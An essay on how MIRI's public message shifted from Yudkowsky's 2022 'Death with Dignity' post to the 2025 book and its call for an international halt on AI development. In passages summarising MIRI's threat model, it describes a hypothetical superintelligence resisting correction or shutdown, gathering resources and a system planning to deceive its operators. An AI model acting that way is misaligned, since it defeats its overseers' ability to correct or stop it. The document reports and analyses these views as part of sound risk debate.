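# From "Death with Dignity" to Political Hope: How MIRI's Public Message Changed, 2022–2026

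## MIRI, its two messages and the possible explanations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and writer, co-founded it in 2000. Nate Soares, its president, left Google to join it in 2014. He was executive director from 2015 to 2023, according to the dates in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Malo Bourgon then took over as chief executive. He had joined in 2012 and risen through administrative roles to chief operating officer, according to MIRI's *Our Team*.

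In April 2022 Yudkowsky told readers of a specialist forum that humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, or even try very hard. He thought survival was out of reach, so he proposed that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers. They wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They added that the situation is "not hopeless", because no one has built one yet and people can still prevent it.

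Both texts forecast the same catastrophe if the world carries on as it is, but they suggest very different responses to it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues may have changed their minds between the two, or they may have adapted their message to different audiences.

### Superintelligence and alignment

In Greenberg's (2026) podcast interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, Bourgon describes superintelligence as an AI system better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans together. He concedes that the word has no standard definition. He says people tend to picture Einstein beside an average person when they should picture an average person beside a mouse. He counts persuasion and strategy among the cognitive tasks, so the objection that clever people seldom run the world does not reassure him.

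The alignment problem is how to build an AI that has the goals its makers intend and keeps them as it grows more capable. MIRI's introductory essay *The Problem* divides it into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe to give a very powerful system. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt whichever goal is chosen. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more fundamental difficulty because of how companies make AI. Engineers write a learning algorithm that adjusts a large network until its behaviour scores well. They don't write the network's goals themselves, so they have little idea what those goals are. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, but it produced people who crave sugar and fat, tastes that once led them to good food and now lead them to junk food.

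Slightly wrong goals do little harm in a weak system. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with such goals would treat human attempts to correct it or switch it off as obstacles, and would gather resources because they help with almost any goal. Its makers could not rely on trial and error, because a single failure might kill everyone.

### From speeding AI up to giving up on a research programme

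Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, the opposite of MIRI's present aim. Bourgon recalled in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update that they had assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped this assumption after looking into it, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities concerned with careful reasoning and with threats to humanity's survival, and Yudkowsky's writings from those years led to the community blog LessWrong. The institute took its present name in 2013 and worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017 its leaders, worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, started a second, more engineering-heavy line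 of research. In December 2020 they declared that this push had largely failed.

In the central passage of MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares described the work that had excited him most, an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align. The aim was to avoid relying on gradient descent, which companies use to train modern systems by repeated small corrections. He called the work a failure in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he still had some hope for the theory. He was more troubled by the slow pace. He argued that alignment researchers had a deadline, and that a project too slow to meet it was worth abandoning for one with a real chance.

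MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the other people's proposals they had seen. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the old lines of work or began new experiments. MIRI had received strong support that year and held no formal winter fundraiser, preferring to make its case to donors once its plans were firmer.

Yudkowsky's gloom in 2022 followed an earlier setback at MIRI, which had told its supporters more than a year before that its best idea was not working. But MIRI had not yet given up on research as the way out. The long-term plans it listed in 2020 were all research plans, and none involved an appeal to governments. It considered housing a wider range of approaches, committing to a new one after a period of exploration, or carrying the old insights forward in another form.

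### Pessimism without fatalism

Soares is a pessimist but not a fatalist, in that he thinks a bad outcome is likely but not that it is fixed whatever anyone does. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports a podcast conversation in which Soares put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%, but said of that outcome, "I don't think it's inevitable."

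He made a similar point in the Brazilian magazine Exame's *"Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes"* (2026). He noted that the book's title begins with "if" and compared it to a warning that everyone aboard a bus will die if it goes over a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but it is sensible to stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds.

Bourgon told Greenberg that many people who comment on the book and on MIRI's advertisements are worried about AI but resigned to it. He thinks this resignation is itself harmful because the more people call a catastrophe inevitable, the less anyone does to stop it.

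Pessimists can also differ in what they still hope for. Technical hope is the expectation that researchers will solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. Political hope is the expectation that governments will agree in time on a halt, meaning an enforced international stop to the development of more capable frontier AI. Bourgon imagines the United States and China starting such a halt and bringing in their allies, while existing AI models stay in use. In 2020 MIRI was still searching for grounds for technical hope, but the hope Soares described to Exame in 2026 is political.

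A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. The reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site for ethics education, felt unable to judge much of the book's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They felt more confident in judging the politics, and found Yudkowsky and Soares more optimistic about it than they were.

### Two routes to survival

A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of hope combine. Either governments impose a halt in time or they do not, and humanity may survive in either case:

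P(survival) = P(halt) × P(survival given a halt) + P(no halt) × P(survival without a halt)

Political hope affects the estimated chance of a halt, while technical hope mostly affects the estimated chance of survival without one. This is because, without a halt, researchers must solve alignment fast enough to keep up with the race. The figures below are invented estimates for one person at two dates, and nobody at MIRI has endorsed them.

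| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt | 1% | 10% |
| Survival given a halt | 60% | 60% |
| Survival without a halt | 2% | 0.5% |
| Contribution of the halt route | 0.6 points | 6 points |
| Contribution of the no-halt route | 1.98 points | 0.45 points |
| Overall chance of survival | about 2.6% | about 6.5% |

Between the two dates, this person's estimate of the chance of survival without a halt falls to a quarter of its earlier value, while their estimate of the overall chance of survival rises about two and a half times. A much smaller rise in the chance of a halt would still have improved the overall odds. With survival without a halt down at 0.5%, a chance of a halt just above 3.5% is enough to exceed the earlier total. At the earlier date, more than three quarters of the overall chance came from researchers succeeding without a halt, whereas at the later date more than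 nine tenths depends on governments. Someone who held the later figures would naturally talk about treaties, and could consistently say both that everyone will probably die and that the situation is not hopeless.

The chance of survival given a halt is only 60% in the example because a halt is, in Bourgon's word, a stopgap. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power, so an agreement that limits computing power weakens with time. Bourgon hopes a halt would last something like 10 or 20 years, during which people would still have to work out how to build superintelligence safely, and he thinks its creation can't be prevented forever.

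The formula also helps interpret the probabilities that MIRI's leaders do give. In MIRI's essay, they put the chance of extinction above 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". That is roughly a claim about the no-halt route, and it doesn't estimate the chance of a halt. Soares's figure of more than 50% covers both routes, but only for the next ten years. People quote both kinds of number as a speaker's P(doom), the usual shorthand for a stated probability of AI catastrophe. A drop from the first kind to the second would not show that anyone had become more hopeful.

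### Changed beliefs or a changed audience

On the belief explanation, the message changed because its authors changed their views about alignment, politics or both. The version in the example best fits MIRI's history: hope for a technical solution kept shrinking while hope for a political one grew from almost nothing.

One possible explanation is that Yudkowsky and Soares changed their message to suit a new audience, while their views stayed much the same. Yudkowsky wrote the 2022 post for people who mostly knew the argument already, many of whom were working on the problem. He might have worried that false comfort would keep these researchers clinging to schemes that could not work. A general reader who has just learned of the danger is more likely to give up and think about something else, so a writer who wants that reader to call a politician has to suggest that calling could help. Publishers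 also have their own reasons to offer hope. In Britain, Penguin advertises Yudkowsky and Soares with the assurance that "it's not too late to change course".

Timing should help distinguish these explanations. A change of belief should follow events that could have caused it, such as an unexpectedly serious response from politicians, while a change made for an audience should appear as soon as the authors face that audience. The two are hard to separate here because, by MIRI's own account, the success of ChatGPT set off a much wider discussion of extinction in 2023, the same year MIRI shifted much of its effort to the general public. The order of events within that year therefore matters. Hope in Yudkowsky's first appearances before lay audiences, when he had little evidence that anyone in power would listen, would support the audience explanation. The belief explanation would be more likely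 if he was as bleak in those appearances as he had been in 2022 and became hopeful only after politicians responded.

Statements to insiders are a more direct test because the audience stays the same. If the authors' beliefs changed, alignment researchers should also have heard about the new political hope and the reasons for it. If only the audience changed, Yudkowsky and Soares should have told specialists in 2025 much the same thing Yudkowsky told them in 2022. A contradiction between public and specialist statements would be strong evidence, but a difference in emphasis would be weaker, since people leave things out for many reasons. In the comments under MIRI's 2024 update, one defender of its approach granted that Yudkowsky's 2023 talk and magazine article present alignment as an open problem without detailing how hard he thinks it is. Such an omission fits the audience explanation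 and doesn't make either message insincere.

MIRI's conduct is also evidence for which explanation is right. If its leaders moved their hope from researchers to governments, they should have moved money and staff as well, and cut back the alignment work they no longer expected to finish in time. If they only began addressing a new audience, the research should have continued much as before. Hiring writers and press officers would do little to distinguish the two explanations, because MIRI would need them in either case.

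Private conduct is even harder to explain as a performance, though it can be difficult to interpret. Gioino reports that Soares told the podcast's host he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade. He therefore stopped years before the 2022 post and had not started again a year after the book. He evidently expected a short future when MIRI gave each message. This fits the audience explanation, but it is only weak evidence against a rise in political hope, because someone whose estimate of survival rose from 2.6% to 6.5% would still have little reason to save for old age.

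Both explanations can be partly true, and each can reinforce the other. A writer who comes to believe that the public will listen has a reason to address the public, and the public's response then provides new evidence about the chance of a halt. Bourgon's view of resignation connects the explanations further. If hopeful talk makes a halt more likely, then talking hopefully to a large audience is a tactic that also gives the speaker a modest reason to feel more hope.

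Some of the change may also come from a difference between the authors. Yudkowsky wrote the 2022 post alone and the 2025 book with Soares. Another comment under the 2024 update suggests that Soares would be less surprised than Yudkowsky by a breakthrough in alignment.

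## What the 2022 posts said

Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He began by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew that it hadn't. He thought Paul Christiano's elaborate alignment schemes had no chance of working before Google's DeepMind destroyed the world. Chris Olah studies what happens inside neural networks, and Yudkowsky expected that, at best, his methods would one day let somebody at DeepMind warn that a half-trained system might be planning to deceive its operators. Management would ask what to do, and nobody would know, because people can notice that a system may be planning to kill them without knowing how to build one that won't. The project would continue because the evidence would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind.

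Yudkowsky still thought the world was better off with Olah in it. He wrote that humanity would die with more dignity if someone had heroically warned the managers than if nobody had looked. It would die with even more dignity if DeepMind and Anthropic, another leading laboratory, stopped work and a less careful company killed everyone instead. Everyone dies in all of these scenarios, but humanity comes closer to surviving in some than in others, and Yudkowsky proposed a unit for measuring how close.

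### Dignity as log odds

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Taking the logarithm to base 2 turns every doubling of the odds into one equal step, called a bit. If p is the chance of survival and b is the log odds in bits, then:

b = log₂(p / (1 − p)), and p = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵇ)

The second formula gives an S-shaped curve, which Yudkowsky called the logistic success curve. It is almost flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. On a scale of log odds it becomes a straight line, and each extra bit is one unit of dignity.

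| Odds of survival | Chance of survival | Chance after one more bit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 32 to 999 | 3.1% | 6.0% | 2.9 points |
| 512 to 999 | 33.9% | 50.6% | 16.7 points |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

If the odds of survival start at 1 to 999, one bit doubles them and raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. Ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 51%. Suppose ten projects each contribute one bit. In percentage points, the first to finish adds only 0.1 and the last adds nearly 17, but losing any one of them would cut the final chance from 51% to 34%. Counting in bits gives every project equal credit, so someone who works early on a problem that looks hopeless gets as much credit as someone who arrives when it is nearly solved.

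This is only encouraging if the other nine projects happen. A single doubling with nothing after it is worth just 0.1 points, and Yudkowsky did not expect many others. When an imaginary reader asks whether humanity would survive with enough bits, he says yes, but predicts that a handful of projects will add a few bits, that bad news will make the situation look even worse, and that everyone will die.

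Counting in bits also doesn't change which of two plans is better, because anything that raises the chance of survival also raises the log odds. It changes how a plan feels to someone whose estimate of survival rounds to 0% with or without it. Yudkowsky was open about this and recommended the reframing "especially on an emotional level". He decided how hard to work by the slope of the curve, which is much steeper near even odds. In the table, a bit gained at even odds adds roughly 170 times as many percentage points as a bit gained at 1 to 999. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off.

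Yudkowsky had once used the same curve to argue for quitting. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue he wrote in 2017, an investor named Amber asks a security expert named Coral to help a company that is building trading drones. The head of the company has no interest in security. Coral says that tactful coaching might improve the company's odds from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, both of which round to 0.0%, and she advises giving up on what nobody can save. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take a project from 15% to 47%, and at 15% she would consider it sensible to look for improvements. Yudkowsky may have kept counting bits in 2022, where Coral would have stopped, because humanity has no other planet, whereas Amber can invest in another drone company.

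### Why he did not expect politics to help

The April post contains little about politics. Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger, because others would always be saying something more comforting. He added that it would not matter much if people did listen, since "this isn't primarily a social-political problem". He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

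Yudkowsky had explained this view at more length in September 2021, in an online question session about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human being. The guests were invited and mostly anonymous, and MIRI published the transcript that November. Asked what researchers should work on, Yudkowsky said that he didn't know and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". When another guest asked whether the main difficulties were technical or social, he said they were technical. Even if a few projects cooperated, he said, or a few major governments that weren't willing to start nuclear wars over the matter, somebody else would build AGI between three months and two years later. The cooperating projects could prevent this only with a powerful aligned AI of their own, and they would not have time to align one.

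A guest objected that this sounded like a coordination problem after all, because humanity was failing to agree not to build the thing. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a telepathic hive mind. He had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but Earth, he said, "was never going to go down that route". He considered the problem technical given any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible.

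His classification of the problem therefore depended on a political forecast. A change in that forecast would have made his message very different, even if his views on alignment had stayed the same.

In the same session, Yudkowsky doubted that frightening the public would help. He said it might cause a delay of three months or two years, but asked what the delay would achieve if everyone still died. Fear might also make it impossible to run the one project able to use a breakthrough, or lead officials to try to build AGI first. One guest said that public hostility had surely slowed human genetic manipulation by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the hostility had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and had driven the science into other countries. He said he didn't want to dismiss the whole strategy but could not see how it would lead to victory.

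Before the transcript appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Critch reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible won't try. Yudkowsky included this point in a preface, adding that at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that his pessimism was about what would happen once the technology had spread further. Bourgon's 2026 complaint about resignation is much the same as Critch's point, so Yudkowsky had acknowledged the danger of such talk months before he wrote the April post.

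### The exceptions in "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 numbered points about why AGI would kill everyone. He thought the list was poorly organised but that publishing it was "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing.

In the fourth point he argued that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing the results. He predicted that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He wrote that if all the powerful developers hold back together, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software comes to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth".

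That exception is close to the halt MIRI later asked for, but in 2022 Yudkowsky did not treat it as a proposal. He then observed that people who openly scorned talk of AGI safety ran some of the large laboratories.

He concluded instead that whoever first had a sufficiently powerful aligned AI would need to use it for a "pivotal act", a single large intervention that stops anyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, though he said he did not advocate it. He wrote that every known pivotal act lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme, and he expected them to stay outside it.

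He was less gloomy about whether alignment was possible in principle. He wrote that nothing on his list would be impossible for human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries. If people had a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He suspected that the ideas that work would turn out to be simple, like the function max(x, 0), which works much better in neural networks than the complicated functions researchers had used for decades before discovering it.

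He also set a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AI that did its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought even this was too much to ask, because there was a deadline and the first serious attempt had to succeed. Either condition alone, he thought, would threaten humanity.

A halt would give people more time, but they would still have only one chance to get the first dangerous system right. On Yudkowsky's 2022 account, a halt would therefore have been very valuable but not sufficient, which is roughly how Bourgon describes it now. Yudkowsky already had most of the reasoning behind the later message, but he did not expect governments to act on it.

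In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares argued that even an alarming AI accident would do little to change policy. He posted it on 6 October, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If he or Yudkowsky grew more hopeful about politics, the 2022 posts suggest that most of the change came after that autumn.

### Readiness, plain speech and the rule against false hope

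Much of the advice in the April post only makes sense if survival is possible. Yudkowsky told readers to stay ready for a "miracle", his word for his model of the situation being wrong in a helpful way. He expected few miracles, noting that an engineer who is fundamentally mistaken about rockets usually gets an earlier explosion and very seldom a rocket that flies perfectly on half the fuel. But if a miracle came, people would need the skills and resources to use it. His example in the 2021 session was a team of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing them, so that a breakthrough would not reach less careful developers.

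Soares used the word dignity in a similar way. In a 2022 review of other people's research plans, he argued that most avoided what he considered the hard problem: an AI's abilities may suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He still saw dignity in working on other real problems, and praised everyone whose plan he had criticised.

Yudkowsky warned readers against assuming that a scheme will work just because everyone is dead if it fails. He thought people who make one such assumption usually make more. If someone makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He also thought that desperate schemes tend to do harm and drain resources from better efforts. By this standard, he would have needed some reason to think treaties had become more likely before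 later putting his hope in them, even if research had failed and nothing else was left.

He was equally firm about honesty. The imaginary questioner asked several times whether it would be clever to exaggerate how much hope there was, to keep people calm and collect resources from supporters, and Yudkowsky refused each time. If good people lie, he wrote, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they lose the ability to coordinate with others or among themselves. If an unexpected hope appeared, they would need to persuade people quickly, but they would already have taught those people not to believe them. He added that he would not give up his ethics for a plan that was going to fail anyway.

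This rule counts against one version of the audience explanation, that Yudkowsky told general readers there was political hope while privately believing there was none. He could still have followed the rule while choosing which of his beliefs to stress. Stating the rule doesn't prove he followed it, but he stated it to the readers most likely to notice if he broke it.

He also recommended talking openly about the danger. He said he had tried for a while not to panic people, but this had worked no better than the other things he had tried, and he no longer had any plans that a panic could disrupt. He thought that in the worlds where people survive, they do so partly because they talked about the danger. He did not want anyone to run through the streets wailing, since that would lead others to associate the truth with people who can't control their emotions. He did not suggest that readers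 lobby governments or campaign among the public, but he had given up one reason for keeping the subject among specialists a year before he began addressing a wider audience.

### How much of it was an April Fools' joke

Near the end, a questioner notices the date and asks whether the post is a joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate. The questioner is relieved, then confused, and asks how to decide which version to believe. Yudkowsky tells him to work out what is true and let nothing else influence the decision. He had introduced this exchange as an easy line of retreat for people who might otherwise do something rash.

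Many readers could not tell how seriously to take the post. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, answered them in a long comment, which he said Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. He said that only the title and the reply about April Fools' Day were jokes. The title was a joke because neither a high estimate of the chance of doom nor a way of motivating yourself is a strategy. The reply was a joke because Yudkowsky half pretended in it that the rest of the post was one. Bensinger said everything else honestly stated Yudkowsky's views, although "0%" was colloquial.

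Bensinger then addressed several things that people might take the title to mean. He confirmed that a plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low, but a small survey of his had shown that not everyone on the research team agreed. He said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. It also had not made pessimism part of its identity or ruled out becoming more optimistic if things improved.

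The joke is in some tension with the rule against comforting lies, because a frightened reader who stopped at "Why, of course!" would have left with a false belief. One commenter, who took some time to decide whether these were Yudkowsky's real thoughts, hesitated to call the post fully candid. But the joke made the post sound less serious than it was, so it isn't a reason to discount the pessimism. Yudkowsky had also used the same phrase about dignity in the session the previous September.

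Bensinger wasn't sure why Yudkowsky had written the post when he did. He guessed that over the years Yudkowsky and Soares had gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", become less sure which concrete actions would help, and come to think that success was more likely if the wider community talked more candidly. When a reader asked what people should do, Bensinger suggested clearer thinking, resolving major disagreements, new approaches to alignment and teams that could exploit a miracle, but did not mention governments. He still considered alignment the most likely place for a crucial good surprise, though he thought Yudkowsky might disagree.

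He also said that Soares's estimates had risen and fallen before. The *Financial Times* had reported Soares in 2014 as giving a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. The spirit of cooperation at a conference in Puerto Rico then impressed him, and for a time he put humanity's chances in double digits. Soares told Bensinger that he lowered them again when the political situation got worse, and separately when he decided that some key people were less capable than he had thought. This supports the belief explanation because political events moved Soares's estimate in both directions years before he had a book to promote.

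### Whether the post was fatalistic

Yudkowsky rejected giving up, though many lines in the post sound fatalistic. He called survival "unattainable" in his opening summary and predicted that after a few more useful projects "we all die". But when his questioner asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight, he replied, "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?"

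Yudkowsky's arithmetic also requires some chance of survival. A chance of exactly 0% stays at 0% when doubled, and its log odds are minus infinity, so nobody could add a bit to it. If the outcome were fixed whatever anyone did, no project, including Olah's, could earn more dignity than doing nothing. Yudkowsky was extremely pessimistic about the outcome, but he thought it depended at least partly on what people did.

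Yudkowsky came closer to fatalism about politics than about research, where he described degrees of failure and a possible miracle. He gave humanity credit for trying to coordinate and thought it more dignified for laboratories to hold back, but he expected nobody to listen and thought that listening would only delay the end. In the 2021 session he had said that Earth was "never" going to restrict computing in the way that might work. Of the beliefs he expressed in these texts, this one differs most plainly from the message of 2025.

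He also told readers not to set their hearts on survival and to care about dignity instead, because they could actually obtain it. A reader who didn't follow the mathematics might easily conclude that there was no point in trying.

### The dispute over the framing

A commenter called AI_WAIFU objected on these grounds and won a good deal of support. AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity is emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and that people who adopted that goal would not fight nearly as hard for it as for a future they wanted. Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the odds unchanged and probably motivate people better.

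*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) offered a different slogan for what Ladish considered the same strategy. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who knows they will probably lose looks for "outs", the draws that could still win the game, and plays as though one of them will come. "Dying with dignity" made Ladish think of terminally ill patients who end their own lives, and his first search results for the phrase were about them too. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing, though he did not know how common this was.

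The slogan has its own weakness, because a card player knows what is in the deck but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Commenters under Ladish's post worried that people would mistake a bad plan for an out, or ruin chances they hadn't noticed while pursuing the one they had. One reader pictured a hundred people playing to their outs and getting in each other's way. Another defended Yudkowsky's wording because, when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified and so choose the better one. Ladish was sure that his version worked better for him, but not that it would work better for most people.

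Bensinger thought both sides were partly right because people's minds differ. He wrote that Yudkowsky was guarding against people losing touch with reality, and AI_WAIFU against people losing the will to work. He advised everyone to try several framings and keep whichever helped, and he did not recommend "Death with Dignity" to everyone doing this kind of work. The comments give some support to his view that people differ. One reader said that the post, together with a report on another alignment proposal, had convinced him to try to solve alignment himself, and another had decided to "somewhat radically" reorganise their life. A third expected the post to strongly demotivate some people. Commenters are hardly a fair sample, though, and the most discouraged people may have stopped reading.

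Several commenters also considered people who had never heard of LessWrong. One warned that the post could damage relations with outsiders, who in his experience valued radical honesty less than the community did. He also thought Yudkowsky underrated public relations as a way to help save the world. Others disagreed, arguing that far fewer people would have taken the danger seriously without Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky therefore had at least some warning in 2022 that this way of talking might not suit a general audience.

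## The first appeals to the general public in 2023

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote for people who already followed the debate about AI. Early in 2023 he addressed listeners to a cryptocurrency podcast, readers of TIME magazine and people at a TED conference, most of whom did not follow it. ChatGPT was a few months old, and MIRI had not yet announced a change of strategy. If talking to the public was enough to make his message hopeful, what he told these audiences should have been hopeful.

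### The Bankless interview

Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a 98-minute episode, on 20 February 2023. The hosts had planned to finish by asking how AI would affect cryptocurrency, but they dropped the subject because it no longer seemed to matter. One of them, Ryan Sean Adams, recorded an introduction warning people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He called Yudkowsky's answers "bereft of hope".

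When Adams asked what a good outcome would look like, Yudkowsky said, "It looks like me being wrong." He told the hosts it had become clear that everyone was going to die, and that he had time for podcasts because he felt burned out and was on a sort of sabbatical. He said he would keep fighting, which he wouldn't do with literally zero hope, and called this going down fighting "with dignity". The phrase came from his April 2022 post, which the people he was addressing had probably never read.

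Yudkowsky did not ask governments to do anything. The other host, David Hoffman, asked him to imagine controlling all AI research for the 2020s. Yudkowsky said he would shut down the large GPU clusters and put the most talented scientists on an island to invent a different kind of AI. But when Adams asked why real countries couldn't agree to be careful, given that they had so far avoided nuclear war, Yudkowsky said AI was much harder.

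He asked the hosts to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of laundry detergent, and that the weapon would spit out gold as it grew until, at some size nobody could calculate, it ignited the atmosphere. He thought humanity might survive if every scientist could calculate that size and gave politicians the same answer. With AI, he said, there was no such number, the politicians didn't understand the problem, and the heads of the major laboratories seemed to him openly contemptuous of it. He asked, without having an answer, how the world could ever get to a ban that covered even North Korea, or to a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster.

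He didn't expect a disaster to help either, much as Soares had argued the previous October. He said the United States had lost a million people to COVID and learned very little. He thought that if robotic cars somehow killed a hundred thousand people, governments would regulate cars. He also predicted that a superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million.

Near the end he said, "I suspect that if there's hope at all, it comes from a technical solution." He reasoned that technical problems at least have solutions in principle. He thought people who hoped for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. They imagined having to stop some bad actor, but he believed it would keep getting easier for anyone to destroy the world with AI.

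He therefore had little to offer a listener who wanted to help. He suggested that people with an unusual talent for finding flaws in secure systems might try alignment. He didn't know what everyone else should do, and he wasn't sure what would follow if 10% of the public came to understand the danger, though he said they might be able to do something later. He expected the interview to do more harm than good, because it would attract people with bad ideas they thought were brilliant. His only other advice was not to make things worse, and he admitted this wasn't much of a message. He had agreed to appear as an experiment, because he thought that when everything is in ruins you might as well tell the truth. Bankless always ends with "action items", and the only one Adams could think of was to look at MIRI.

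Adams remarked that Yudkowsky sounded more dire than ever. Yudkowsky explained that he had run out of approaches to try and that AI was now powerful enough for him to say what he had thought for a while without completely baffling people. He dated much of his despair to 2015, when powerful people finally noticed the danger and the result was OpenAI. The public's greater readiness to listen made him more willing to be bleak, which is the opposite of what the audience explanation predicts.

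### What the TIME essay demanded

On 29 March an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky responded the same day in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he hadn't signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach the abilities it had in 2023, and he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

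His forecast had not improved. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". As in 2022, he considered survival possible in principle but saw no plan for achieving it.

The new part was a list of actions for governments. Each main demand addressed an obstacle that Yudkowsky had cited in 2021 or 2022 as a reason stopping AI would not work.

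| Earlier obstacle | Demand in TIME |
|---|---|
| If the careful developers hold back, someone else builds AGI within about two years | An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries |
| GPUs are everywhere | Shut down all the large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold |
| Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware | A ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which governments lower over the years |
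| Some governments will not cooperate | Immediate multinational agreements, and a willingness to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike |

He wrote that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were trying to prevent a disaster and not seeking an advantage. If he could write the laws however he liked, he might exempt AI systems trained only on biology problems, without text from the internet, and only if their training stopped before they could talk or plan. He would drop even this exemption if it complicated matters.

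Yudkowsky also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to reduce the risk of large AI training runs.

On Bankless, Yudkowsky still described a version of his 2022 pivotal act, in which an aligned AI turned the world's GPUs into Rubik's cubes. Five weeks later he asked governments to control the GPUs instead, which did not require solving alignment first.

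### Whether he expected governments to agree

He gave no odds in the magazine. He wrote that if governments made this change, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened, and that a child named Nina, who had just lost her first tooth, might live. Friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first heard about the danger, they said that maybe nobody should build AGI, then. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he had not heard such a sensible reaction from the industry in 20 years.

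The next day, an interviewer asked Yudkowsky what the essay was for, since governments would probably not adopt such a treaty. Yudkowsky said he had also thought adoption very unlikely, but his friends had kept contradicting him with reports of how people outside the technology industry reacted.

He was blunter in a Twitter note on 31 March, which LessWrong's copy of the essay includes. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal, and he wrote, "I expect that we all die." He had spent 20 years trying to create other options because he doubted that this last resort was available. But he added that if a lot of people woke up one day and decided they didn't want to die, a coalition of nuclear powers could do what he had described, "and maybe we wouldn't die".

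Someone who read only the magazine would have seen the demand without this forecast. That supports the audience explanation only slightly, because he posted the forecast in public within two days and had hardly sounded confident in the essay.

### The dispute over force

Most of the criticism was about the airstrike. Futurism, a technology news site, summarised his solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used. Some readers accused him of calling for violence, and others thought he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign.

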